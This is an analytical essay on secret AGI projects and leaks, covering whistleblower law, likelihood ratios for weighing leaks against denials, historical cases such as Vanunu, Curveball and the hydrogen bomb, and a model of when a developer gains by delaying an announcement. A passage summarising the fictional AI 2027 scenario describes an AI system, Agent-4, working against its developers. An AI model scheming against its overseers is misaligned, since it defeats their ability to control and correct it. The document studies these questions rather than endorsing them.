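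The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report to Congress, regulators or their own managers. Besides lawbreaking, they could report security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay. These terms would fit a hidden AGI project much better than California's do, but the bill has not become law.

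The European Union extended its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. Unlike the American rules, the directive can protect a person who goes to the press. That person must normally have reported to the authorities first and seen no proper action within three months, or six in some cases. There are exceptions, including for an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The definition of a breach is again a problem, because the AI Act mainly covers marketed models, and a model that never leaves the laboratory may break no rule that an employee could report.

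Financial rewards may encourage whistleblowing more than legal protection does. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, an employee who could show that it had misled investors about a hidden system might have a claim worth millions. People working on a classified government project would not have that option, and could go to prison for telling a reporter.

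## How far to believe a leak and how far an official statement

When an insider tells a reporter about hidden AGI, the public and rival governments usually have to judge both whether a hidden programme exists and whether it has reached AGI. An invoice for chips, a staff list or a memo with a project's code name may be enough to show that the programme exists. These documents can't show that a system matches people at most cognitive work, because the engineers who wrote them may have been too hopeful or meant something else by AGI.

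Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is running a hidden programme, and a 10% chance that such a programme, if it exists, has reached AGI. For that reader, the chance of hidden AGI is then 5%. If leaked payroll records prove that the programme exists, the chance rises only to 10%. To go higher, the reader needs evidence of what the system can do, such as test results or records of its work. The best evidence would be something outsiders can check for themselves. If the leaker published the system's proof of a famous unproved conjecture, mathematicians could check it without trusting the leaker, though it would still show only one ability.

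### How much a report should change a belief

The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how many times likelier the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To use it, turn the belief into odds, multiply by the ratio, and turn the result back into a percentage:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A belief of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Suppose a newspaper then publishes internal documents about the system's abilities, and such a leak is ten times likelier if the programme really has AGI. The odds become 10 to 19, which is a belief of 10/29, or about 34%. If an independent second source comes forward with evidence that has a ratio of 5, the odds rise to 50 to 19, or about 72%. (These figures are also invented.)

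After one strong leak, the claim is still more likely false than true, at 34%, because it was so unlikely to begin with. In the earlier example of a rival weighing an attack, 34% would be enough to make cheap sabotage worthwhile but not an open attack. The rise to 72% depends on the second source being independent of the first. If two newspapers have spoken to the same engineer, the second article has a ratio of about 1, and belief should stay at 34%.

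A denial that the company would issue whether or not the story was true also has a ratio of 1, so it changes nothing. A denial is informative only when lying is harder than telling the truth. Suppose a listed company denies every false story about hidden AGI but, for fear of a lawsuit, denies only 40% of the true ones. Its denial has a ratio of 0.4 and cuts belief from 34% to about 17%. But whenever such a company declined to comment, it would reveal that the story was true, because it denies all the false ones. Companies therefore have good reason to refuse to comment on any rumour, true or false.

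Suppose there is no leak, and the company itself announces AGI. If it would do so 90% of the time when the claim was true and 30% of the time when it was false, the ratio is 3, and a belief of 5% rises only to about 14%. The company's authority adds little to the claim's credibility because the company would often make the claim even when it was false.

### When the official statement is better evidence

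The ranking depends on how often each kind of evidence would appear if the claim were false. The table shows this with more invented figures, starting each time from a 5% belief that the claim is true.

| Evidence | Chance of it if true | Chance of it if false | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous rumour | 60% | 30% | 2 | 10% |
| Company's claim, no cost for lying | 90% | 30% | 3 | 14% |
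| Documented leak | 20% | 2% | 10 | 34% |
| Company's claim, heavy penalty for lying | 60% | 2% | 30 | 61% |
| Reluctant admission | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 68% |
| Company's claim, confirmed by outside evaluators | 72% | 1.2% | 60 | 76% |

A penalty for lying also makes honest companies more cautious, which is why the chance of a true claim falls from 90% to 60% in the table. The claim still becomes ten times stronger as evidence, because the penalty deters a much larger share of false claims. Securities law provides such a penalty, though perhaps not a large enough one, and damage to reputation is another. NATO StratCom COE's *Intelligence and Strategic Communication* (2025) warns governments that inaccurate or exaggerated disclosures undercut their credibility. But reputation works best as a penalty on speakers who expect to need to be believed again, and a company may announce AGI only once.

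In the last row, outside evaluators confirm 80% of true claims and wrongly confirm 4% of false ones. The ratio between these two rates would be much lower with a weaker test, or with evaluators whom the company chose and could dismiss.

A claim to have AGI is an admission if the speaker stands to lose by making it. A laboratory with a product to sell, as OpenAI had in September 2026, gains from the claim, so its statement is closer to an advertisement. If a government that feared a preventive attack admitted under questioning to having AGI, listeners should take the admission seriously.

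An official can also ask for trust while offering no way to check. In February 2022 the US State Department said it had intelligence that Russia was preparing a fake video of Ukrainian aggression. Just Security's *Ukraine and the New Politics of Faux Transparency* describes how the reporter Matt Lee repeatedly asked for evidence. Ned Price, the department's spokesman, replied that the government declassified information only when it was confident in it. Russia invaded Ukraine three weeks later, so the broader American warnings were right, but the invasion doesn't show that the video existed. A laboratory that announced AGI but kept its test results secret for security reasons would be asking for the same kind of trust.

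### The Mythos drafts

On 26 March 2026 the public learned of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not yet announced. Fortune (2026) credits the discovery to its reporter Beatrice Nolan. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that Anthropic kept the text, images and documents for its website in a central store. Uploaded files were public unless staff changed the setting, which they had apparently forgotten to do for some of them. Anyone with some technical knowledge could list the store's contents and download them without a login.

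In *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, Nolan (2026) drew on two researchers who had separately located and reviewed the material, Roy Paz of the company LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge. Pauwels counted close to 3,000 unpublished files. Most were old banners and logos, but one image had a title about an employee's parental leave, and a PDF described a retreat for European chief executives at an 18th-century English manor. These mundane files helped to authenticate the rest, because a forger is unlikely to have invented thousands of discarded images and then placed them in Anthropic's own store.

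In the draft announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". It claimed that the model scored dramatically higher than its previous best, Claude Opus 4.6, in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It also called the model far ahead of any other AI in cyber capabilities, and expected a wave of models to follow that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic therefore planned to give organisations early access so that they could strengthen their code. The model was very expensive to run and not ready for general release.

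Two versions of the draft appeared online the next day, and The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) found that they matched Fortune's account. They differed only in the model's name, which was Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. Whoever made the Capybara version forgot to change the subtitle, which still named Claude Mythos. Real editors make that sort of mistake, though a clever forger could imitate it.

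When Fortune contacted Anthropic, the company closed the data store and confirmed that it was testing a new model with a few early customers, which left little reason to doubt that the model existed. A spokesperson called the model "a step change" and "the most capable we've built to date". Anthropic blamed "human error" for the leak and described the files as early drafts of content it was considering for publication.

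The confirmation added much less to the evidence about the model's abilities. Anthropic acknowledged advances in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity, but in the statements Nolan quotes it did not repeat the claim that the model was far ahead of every rival in cyber. Its admission of a security lapse is easier to believe than its description of its next product as a step change, because only the admission was against its interest.

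Leaked documents are often more candid than official ones because their authors did not expect outsiders to read them. But Anthropic had written these drafts for the public, so their claims about how good Mythos was deserved about as much trust as those in any other launch announcement. A private email in which an engineer told a colleague that the model was disappointing, or frightening, would have been better evidence.

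Days later, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Programmers could read that code to see how the tool worked, whereas the Mythos drafts contained only Anthropic's description of Mythos.

### What became of Q*

The reports about OpenAI's project Q* ("Q-star") came with no documents. On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters added that some people at OpenAI thought Q* might be a breakthrough in the search for AGI. The only ability it described was solving certain mathematical problems at the level of schoolchildren, which had made researchers optimistic about what would follow.

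Reuters relied on two unnamed people and had not seen the letter. The Verge then quoted a source who said the board had never received one. When The Verge asked Altman about Q* a week later, he replied, "No particular comment on that unfortunate leak." Many readers reasonably took this as confirmation that something real had leaked, but his reply gave no information about AGI.

In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project had a new code name, Strawberry. Two months later OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and the press widely identified it as the product of that research. If so, the sources were right that the project existed and that it mattered. o1 scored well above the earlier GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it was not AGI by any common standard. A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI found that concerns about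 safety or the pace of development had not caused it, which weakened the suggestion that Q* had contributed to it.

Researchers at a leading laboratory are often excited about a new method, and some of them will always think it leads to AGI, so reports of their excitement would appear fairly often even if nobody had AGI. A reader in 2023 who became much more confident that a new reasoning method existed, but only slightly more confident that AGI did, would have judged well.

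### Vanunu, Natanz and Curveball

Governments have had more practice at judging reports of secret weapons. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre from 1976 to 1985, gave *The Sunday Times* about 60 photographs he had secretly taken inside the plant. The newspaper had bought the forged Hitler diaries three years earlier, and this time it checked carefully. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked on British nuclear weapons, questioned Vanunu at length, and Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, studied Vanunu's photographs and account. On 5 October 1986 the newspaper reported that Israel had built 100 to 200 nuclear weapons.

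Israeli agents had by then lured Vanunu to Rome and kidnapped him. An Israeli court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but it is unlikely to have kidnapped and imprisoned a man who had made his story up. The number of weapons is less certain, because photographs of a plant can show what it makes much more clearly than how much. Independent experts now commonly estimate about 90 warheads, so the newspaper's figure was probably too high.

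The report about Natanz came from a source with an obvious motive to mislead. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It gave locations and described Natanz as a nuclear fuel plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, a small American research group, then bought commercial satellite pictures and concluded in December that Natanz was probably a uranium enrichment plant. In February 2003 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Natanz and saw about 160 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and huge underground halls being built for many more.

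The exiles were right about the site at Natanz, and outsiders proved it within six months. Iran's intentions for it took much longer to judge, because the same plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Being right once also did not make the exiles reliable. In 2015 the same group announced another secret enrichment site and offered a photograph of its door. Analysts traced the photograph to the website of an Iranian company that sold safes.

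Curveball was the American code name for Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in lorries and that he had worked on the project. He offered plenty of technical detail but no documents, photographs or samples. The Germans passed about 100 reports to the United States but would not let American officers question him. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the lorries used, and analysts explained it away as perhaps temporary. Another defector seemed to support his story, but American military intelligence had already judged that man a fabricator.

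In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented Curveball's story to the United Nations Security Council as an eyewitness account. A few days later, UN inspectors visited the site Curveball had described and found nothing to support his story. The United States invaded Iraq in March, and its search teams never found the mobile laboratories. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in 2004, and in 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

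Powell's listeners were hearing one man's story, Curveball's, repeated by others, though they may have thought that an insider, the CIA and the secretary of state were each vouching for it. Like Vanunu, Curveball told a detailed story and had the right profession. But experts questioned Vanunu and studied his photographs before publication, and inspectors walked through Natanz within months. Nobody in Washington insisted on a comparable check of Curveball before relying on him.

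### Do people trust secrets too much?

Most people who read about a leak can't question the source, so they have to judge the information by how it looks. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested whether people trust information more just because it has been secret.

The article *how secrecy can distort data* (2013) describes research whose first experiment involved 97 Americans recruited online. Each played a State Department adviser and decided whether the United States should support four foreign politicians. They saw one good fact and one bad fact about each politician. Some were told that the bad facts had been classified and the good ones were public, and the others were told the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 2.53 when the bad facts were secret and 3.01 when the good facts were. The gap of 0.48 is 12% of the scale's range.

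In the second experiment, 56 students read two real policy papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. Students who believed the council's paper had been secret rated its quality 8 out of 11 on average, compared with 6.89 among those who believed it had always been public. Richey (2013) reports a smaller overall gap in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, with averages of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public.

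In the third experiment, people read a real council memo from 1978 about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) reproduces the researchers' summary, in which people who thought the memo had been secret judged it more useful, important and accurate, and thought the council had acted more wisely on it. A president who said secret intelligence had persuaded him that a rival had AGI might therefore win more support than one who made the same case from public facts.

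These are modest effects in small samples, and the topics were obscure enough that few participants would have had firm opinions. There seems to be no published direct replication, but some later experiments found related effects. In an online experiment for the Stanford study *Leaked emails and American political knowledge*, people generally found leaked emails more credible than other political information from anonymous sources. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports survey experiments in which statements by unnamed officials could raise public support for using force, because people inferred that the policy would succeed.

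Across two experiments, *Audience perceptions of government documents as news sources* (Sparks and Wagner, 2025) found that people judged messages more credible when they came from government or elite sources. This is compatible with the secrecy effect, since the secret papers in the Colorado team's experiments were also government papers. A leaked internal document from a famous laboratory might gain credibility from both its official origin and its secrecy. An anonymous employee's unsupported claim would have less in its favour. None of these experiments tested a leak against an official denial of the same story, which is the choice people would face after a report of hidden AGI.

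Trusting secrets isn't obviously a mistake. A reader of Schneier's blog reasonably pointed out that governments keep the minutes of high-level meetings secret so that people can speak frankly. A document that was once secret may well be franker than one written for publication. The classified label is a clue to why somebody wrote the document, even when the words are the same, but it is a weak clue and doesn't help when the secret document was a draft press release. Travers himself told an interviewer that relying on secrecy sometimes works and sometimes doesn't.

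A company that wants to refute a leak should release as much unredacted material as it can. In experiments by Nyhan et al. (2021), complete official documents consistently lowered belief in conspiracy theories, while documents with blacked-out passages lowered it less or not at all. A laboratory would probably have to black out much of a report on its best model, and readers might imagine that the hidden passages describe AGI.

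### Forged and planted leaks

The 34% figure for a documented leak is based on the assumption that convincing documents would appear only 2% of the time if the company had no AGI. If forgeries became common enough to raise that to 10%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 2, and the same leak would raise belief only to about 10%. Forgers therefore make honest whistleblowers less credible even if nobody believes the forgeries. AI probably makes this worse, since a model that writes good technical reports can also fabricate one about a rival laboratory, with plausible test scores.

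Forged papers have misled governments before. In the months before the Iraq war, American officials obtained letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The International Atomic Energy Agency received copies in February 2003 and found gross errors. One letter dated 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. Checking the names and dates took little time, and anyone could have done it sooner. A forged AI company memo might contain similar mistakes, such as naming a manager who had already resigned or a data centre that had not yet opened.

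Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, note that disinformation often cites reputable sources to make a false story more credible. Readers who see a screenshot of a Reuters article about hidden AGI should look for the article itself.

Because forgeries exist, a developer that really had hidden AGI could also call the evidence fake, and some people would believe it. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend". EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* describes experiments in which politicians responded to true scandals by alleging misinformation. In the published study, the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that these false allegations raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in text, but largely failed to do so when it was shown on video. A video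 of an AI system at work might therefore be harder to dismiss than a memo about it, at least until people expect video to be fake too.

Sometimes the supposed author of a leaked document confirms that it is genuine. On 1 March 1917 American newspapers published a telegram in which Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. British intelligence had intercepted it, and many Americans suspected that the British had forged it to draw them into the First World War. Two days later Zimmermann confirmed that the telegram was real. He had nothing to gain from the admission, and it settled the question of forgery.

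A company could also plant a leak. If investors trust leaks more than announcements, an executive might prefer to have an "insider" hint at AGI to a friendly reporter, which would be more credible and avoid signing a statement that could mislead shareholders. The more often companies did this, the less reason investors would have to believe leaks. A leak is more convincing when it clearly harms the company, as Vanunu's harmed Israel, and when the leaker takes a real risk by speaking.

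### What an intelligence service can check

A foreign intelligence service can check a leak against information the public doesn't have. If its spies have already reported a code name that also appears in a newspaper's documents, the documents look much more likely to be real. The service may also know that the supposed leaker never had access to the project. Its first task is to find out whether the newspaper and its own spies have the same source, because otherwise it could count one person twice, as the Americans nearly did with Curveball.

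NATO forces have a formal system for judging sources and information. An officer grades the source's reliability from A to F and the information's credibility from 1 to 6. Information needs confirmation from other sources to get a 1. The two grades are supposed to be independent, so that a trusted spy can get a poor credibility grade for an unlikely story, but in practice officers tend to let their opinion of the source decide both. An engineer blowing the whistle for the first time would get an F, which is a sensible place to start because it means only that nobody can judge his reliability yet.

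Professionals are also quicker to suspect deception, sometimes with good reason. In April 1943 British intelligence left a corpse in the sea off Spain, dressed as a Royal Marines officer and carrying false letters about an invasion of Greece. Spanish officials let the Germans copy the letters. German intelligence checked them and judged them genuine, and they fitted what Hitler already feared about the Balkans. The Allies landed in Sicily instead that July. A service whose leaders are convinced that a rival is close to AGI could make the same mistake with a forged test report.

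The largest difference is that a state can sometimes test what it obtains. If a leaker describes a new training method, the state's own laboratories can try it on a small model and see within weeks whether it helps. A newspaper could hire an expert to judge whether the method was plausible, but few could afford to try it. If the state's intelligence service has stolen the model's weights, the state can run the model, give it a month's work from a ministry and compare the results with those of the ministry's staff. It would then know more about whether the developer had AGI than anyone who had only read the leak or heard the announcement.

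## How the risk of a leak changes the decision to announce

A developer that conceals AGI will probably have to face the reaction of its rivals and investors eventually. Waiting delays that by some months, but the news may leak first. Whether the delay is worth that risk depends on how likely a leak is and how much more harm it would do than an announcement.

### Why a leak can do more harm

A developer that announces AGI can choose a quiet week, whereas a leak might come during a blockade of Taiwan or on a day when share prices are already falling. The developer also can't control how a leak is worded. Insiders often leak because something has frightened or angered them, so the first account the public reads is likely to dwell on the danger, and it may quote a memo that wasn't written for the public.

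The limits and checks that might reassure Beijing take time to arrange, so an early leak could leave a government with only promises to offer.

A leak also reveals the secrecy itself, which gives rivals another reason to distrust the developer. In the earlier invented example, once China's leaders knew the United States had AGI, they saw a 20% chance that it would threaten their survival. That figure assumed a 50% chance that the United States would abuse a decisive advantage if it got one. If discovering months of concealment raised the 50% to 75%, the overall chance would rise to 30%. The Americans might have stayed silent only to finish their safety tests, but China's leaders would find it hard to distinguish that from preparing an attack.

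China's leaders would then want to know what else the United States was hiding. US officials might truthfully answer that they were hiding nothing, but they would be hard to believe, because a month earlier they had let China's leaders think there was no AGI. A company that had flatly denied having AGI would find it even harder to convince anyone.

A leak can also do less harm than an announcement, mainly when people only half believe it. A series of vague leaks could prepare investors and ministries gradually, much as regular reports would. A doubted leak also lets a rival's leaders put off their response, because they can decline to discuss a newspaper story but can hardly ignore a president's televised declaration that his country has AGI. Forty years after Mordechai Vanunu revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme, Israel's neighbours have still not had to respond to an official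 declaration that it has nuclear weapons.

Lying to exploit this doubt is risky, because if a company denies a true story and documents later prove the story, the denial becomes part of the scandal. A company that says "no comment" can benefit from the doubt almost as much without lying.

### A rule for waiting

The following rule is only an illustration, with invented figures, of how these harms combine with the chance of a leak. Let *A* be the harm from announcing, *L* the harm from exposure by a leak, *b* the benefit of each month of secrecy, and *h* the exposure rate (*λ* in the earlier model of insiders).

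Suppose the developer can announce today or wait one month and announce then. If it waits, it gains *b*. With probability *h* the secret comes out during the month and the developer pays *L*. Otherwise it announces as planned and pays *A*. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

*hL* + (1 − *h*)*A* − *b*,

which is less than *A* only if

*b* > *h* × (*L* − *A*).

If *L* − *A* is 30, secrecy must be worth more than 3 a month when *h* is 0.1, and more than 0.3 a month when *h* is 0.01. Under the leak rate invented earlier, these exposure rates correspond to about 1,000 and 100 insiders.

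If the figures stay the same, the developer faces the same choice next month and should make the same decision. A plan to stay silent for *T* months gives, on average, (1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*)/*h* months of secrecy, counting the month of a leak as a full month. Its advantage over announcing today is that number multiplied by *b* − *h*(*L* − *A*). A longer plan makes the gain or loss larger but can't turn a loss into a gain.

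For example, suppose secrecy is worth 2 units a month and the developer plans to keep it for a year. With 1,000 insiders, it can expect about seven months of secrecy and ends up about 7 units worse off than if it had announced at once. With 100 insiders, it can expect more than eleven months and ends up about 19 units better off. With 1,000 insiders, even three more months of secrecy would leave the developer worse off, because the expected harm from a leak in each month exceeds the benefit of staying secret.

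### When the figures change

In practice the figures change, some of them because of the developer's own choices. If *L* − *A* is 30, each additional insider with a 0.01% monthly chance of exposing the secret adds 0.003 to the expected monthly loss from secrecy. Fifty more safety reviewers would therefore add 0.15 a month, which seems small if they might catch a catastrophic fault. A developer that already has 1,000 insiders can't reasonably refuse to consult fifty experts for fear of leaks.

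Foreign officials, by contrast, don't owe the developer any loyalty. If a private notice reached twenty of them and each independently had a 1% monthly chance of exposing the secret, together they would add about an 18% chance of exposure each month. Private notification therefore works better as a warning a few days before an announcement than as a way of sharing a secret for a year.

A president who knows the secret could instead make the rule favour concealment more strongly. The AI Futures Project essay on secret AGI suggests that the White House could help prevent whistleblowing and help discredit anyone who spoke anyway, which would reduce both *h* and *L*. The rule includes only harm to whoever applies it, so it treats discrediting an honest witness as a benefit.

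Secrecy is worth less once a rival's spies have learned of the AGI. Suppose it is worth 1 a month at first, of which 0.8 comes from the rival's ignorance and 0.2 from the public's. Each month, the rival's spies have a 10% chance of finding out, and the news has a 2% chance of becoming public. With *L* − *A* at 30, that 2% chance means secrecy must be worth more than 0.6 a month to justify waiting. As the chance that the spies have succeeded grows, the expected benefit of secrecy shrinks, and after seven months it is below 0.6. The developer should then announce, even if it has seen no sign of a spy.

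*L* depends on how likely people are to believe the leak. Suppose that announcing does 20 units of harm, a leak that people believe does 60, and a leak that they doubt does 10. The 10 includes the harm from a later announcement, which is smaller because people half expect it. If there is an 80% chance that people will believe the leak, *L* is 50. If the chance is only 20%, *L* is 20, the same as announcing, so any benefit from secrecy makes it worthwhile. But this assumes that the rumour makes the later announcement less harmful. If the announcement would still do 20 units of harm, a doubted leak would lead to at least as much harm in total as announcing at the start.

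The table compares the total loss from each choice when *A* is 20, *L* is 50 and secrecy is worth 1 a month. A developer that hides AGI announces it after six months. A developer that warns the rival does so a few days before announcing. The warning adds 3 to the loss, because it gives the rival a head start, and reduces the loss from the announcement by 6 if the rival finds it reassuring, or by 1 if the rival distrusts it.

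| Situation | Hide it for six months | Warn the rival, then announce | Announce now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 insiders, rival reassured | 16 | 17 | 20 |
| 1,000 insiders, rival reassured | 29 | 17 | 20 |
| 1,000 insiders, rival distrustful | 29 | 22 | 20 |

Concealment comes out narrowly best for a small team whose secrecy has some benefit. If secrecy were worth 0.8 a month, a warning would be slightly better. With a large team, hiding AGI is clearly the worst choice, and the choice between the other options depends on whether the rival would listen to a warning.

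### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

In September 1949 American scientists detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test. *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes how President Truman at first wanted to keep this secret to avoid a panic. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, helped persuade him to announce it. One argument was that the Soviet Union would probably announce the test soon anyway, so a few weeks of silence would have gained little. Truman issued a short, calm statement on 23 September.

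The test set off a secret argument in Washington over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that might be up to 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. On 1 November Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, who sat on the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear work, argued in a television debate that there was not too much atomic secrecy. He called the subject "top secret", then told viewers that scientists wanted a bomb with a thousand times the effect of the one dropped on Nagasaki, to show what they would give away if the rules were looser. Wellerstein suspects that Johnson was rambling to win an argument and did not mean to leak anything.

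The press didn't pick up the remark for more than two weeks. During that time, Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, sent Truman the views of all five members of the Atomic Energy Commission. They expected public discussion very soon, and warned that without an early statement from the president, conjecture, leaks and inflammatory remarks might drive it. They also doubted that Truman could keep his decision secret, whatever it was.

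Truman's advisers disagreed about whether to build the hydrogen bomb and whom to tell. Lilienthal and two other commissioners wanted him to decide against the bomb for now and say so publicly. The remaining two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international controls. If that failed, they wanted the United States to build the bomb and announce that it was doing so. The historians Galison and Bernstein report that Karl Compton, who chaired the Pentagon's research board, wanted Truman to build the bomb and keep the decision secret.

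On 18 November *The Washington Post* put Johnson's remark on its front page. Truman was furious and barred officials and scientific advisers from discussing the bomb in public, but more stories appeared in January. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Johnson's committee and wanted the bomb, told Truman that at least one member was threatening to speak out in Congress unless he approved it. On 31 January 1950 the three advisers Truman had chosen recommended going ahead. He accepted their recommendation in a seven-minute meeting and announced the decision the same day.

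Historians differ over how far the leak forced Truman's decision. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that Truman told him they could have re-examined the question quietly if Senator Johnson had not spoken, but that after so much talk Truman had to go ahead. Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably forced the decision. But Truman was overruling Lilienthal, whom he liked, and may have found it easier to blame a senator. Galison and Bernstein call the decision "virtually inevitable", given Truman's own inclinations, his concern about public and congressional opinion, and his respect for the advice of Dean Acheson, his secretary of state. A 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books argues that Truman made up his mind before any real public debate, and hurried so that nobody could force him.

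The leak probably changed the date of Truman's decision more than its outcome. By 19 January the military chiefs' arguments had persuaded him, and he asked Acheson for an early report because public discussion was spreading.

Because of the hurry, an alternative to building the bomb went unconsidered. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi had suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, which the United States could have policed by detecting tests from a distance. According to the *New York Review* essay, nobody turned this into a proposal for Truman. Galison and Bernstein cite a poll in which 73% supported the bomb and 18% opposed it, but about half wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first. The leak created enough publicity to rush Truman, but his order of silence kept the scientists who knew most out of the discussion.

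Truman's announcement also shows that careful wording gives little control over press coverage. He said only that he had told the commission to "continue its work" on atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, and that the work would go on until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman Library, 1950). The next day, *The New York Times* reported in its headline that Truman had ordered the hydrogen bomb built.

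The case is weaker evidence about rivals. The physicist Hans Bethe had feared that a public argument would push the Soviet Union into a race, but the *New York Review* essay finds no sign that Soviet leaders had hesitated. They already knew from their own scientists and the spy Klaus Fuchs that such a bomb might be possible. Johnson had also revealed only an argument over a weapon that nobody yet knew how to build, and a rival would learn much more from a leak about a working AGI.

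The day after his announcement, Truman learned that Fuchs had been spying. Six weeks later, he sped up the work by secretly ordering an all-out programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the Fuchs case "definitely influenced" that order. Truman's response was the opposite of what the simple rule suggests, which is that learning a rival already knows is a reason to be more open, since there is less left to protect.

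### A fictional leak, and acting on rumour

*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025 to explore a forecast. In it, an American company, OpenBrain, secretly builds Agent-4, a system better than any human at AI research. Some of the company's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them and describe these in a memo. In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the memo to *The New York Times*, which also reports that Agent-4 could automate most office jobs and has alarming abilities with biological weapons.

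The public, already suspicious of AI, turns on the company, encouraged by Chinese and Russian propaganda bots. Congress issues subpoenas. European leaders accuse the United States of creating "rogue AGI" and call for a pause. America's allies are especially angry because Washington had been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models. A misleading partial disclosure can evidently make later exposure worse.

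China's government learns less from the story than the American public does, because its spies had already reported on the previous system and the plans for Agent-4. By October, OpenBrain's secrecy was mainly keeping information from Americans and their allies. The White House, which had known about the project, tells voters that the company had been out of control and sets up a joint committee to oversee it. The worried researchers can then ask that committee to shut down Agent-4.

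The leak therefore harms OpenBrain and probably benefits everyone else. A company that applied the rule using only its own losses would count public scrutiny as a harm, and might hide a system that the public badly needed to know about. Kokotajlo and his colleagues invented these events, so the story is evidence only of what some informed people found plausible in 2025. The leak in their story also concerns a dangerous system, and a leak about a well-behaved AGI might cause much less anger.

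Rivals might act before anything leaks. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Abiri argues that the perception that an adversary is months from AGI could destabilise international order, because rivals "will act on rumors rather than facts". Abiri offers little support beyond a 2023 magazine article on the AI race. *AI 2027*, discussed in the next paragraph, illustrates the prediction, but it is fiction and so isn't evidence of how real governments would act.

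A leak may prompt rival governments to act, but it is not certain to. According to the *New York Review* essay, a mistaken fear of what Hitler was doing helped push Franklin Roosevelt to make the atomic bomb a top priority in 1941. But Soviet leaders waited a year before acting on much better information about British research. Governments seem more willing to act on a rumour when it fits what they already fear and the action is easy, as spying and extra research are.

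If even this weaker version of Abiri's claim is true, secrecy is less valuable. When a rival is already responding to rumours, silence does little to keep it calm, and the rumours may exaggerate what the developer has. A developer falsely rumoured to have AGI would have strong reason to let outsiders inspect its systems.

### Preparing for a leak

A developer that decides to delay its announcement should have a public statement ready from the first day. It should update the statement whenever the system changes, and write a separate version for a leak that reveals only part of the truth. The statement should explain what the system can and can't do, who has been overseeing it and why the developer kept quiet. One named person should have authority to release it within an hour of a leak.

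The public learned of Claude Mythos when Anthropic's own draft announcement leaked, so a developer hiding AGI should protect its draft statement and keep it off the system that runs its website.

The statement will be most useful in the hours before a story appears. When a reporter calls with genuine documents and asks for comment, *h* rises almost to 1, so another month of secrecy would have to be worth nearly all of *L* − *A* to justify waiting. If the developer announces immediately, it can at least give its own account first. If it has no statement ready, its lawyers may not agree on the wording before the newspaper publishes.

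Outside evaluators need to have started even earlier, because testing a system for AGI takes time. Several evaluators from different organisations should examine it under a confidentiality agreement that lets them publish their findings as soon as the news breaks, without the developer's approval. If they needed permission, the public would reasonably discount their findings.

Only governments can open an official channel between Washington and Beijing, so a company preparing one would have to tell some officials, who might leak. Routine use of the channel beforehand would help people at both ends tell a genuine message from a hoax. Dean also planned in 1949 that if Moscow refused to talk about controls, the United States would publish an account of its efforts. A government could prepare a similar record about AGI, and it would be far more convincing if the private talks had begun before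 the leak.

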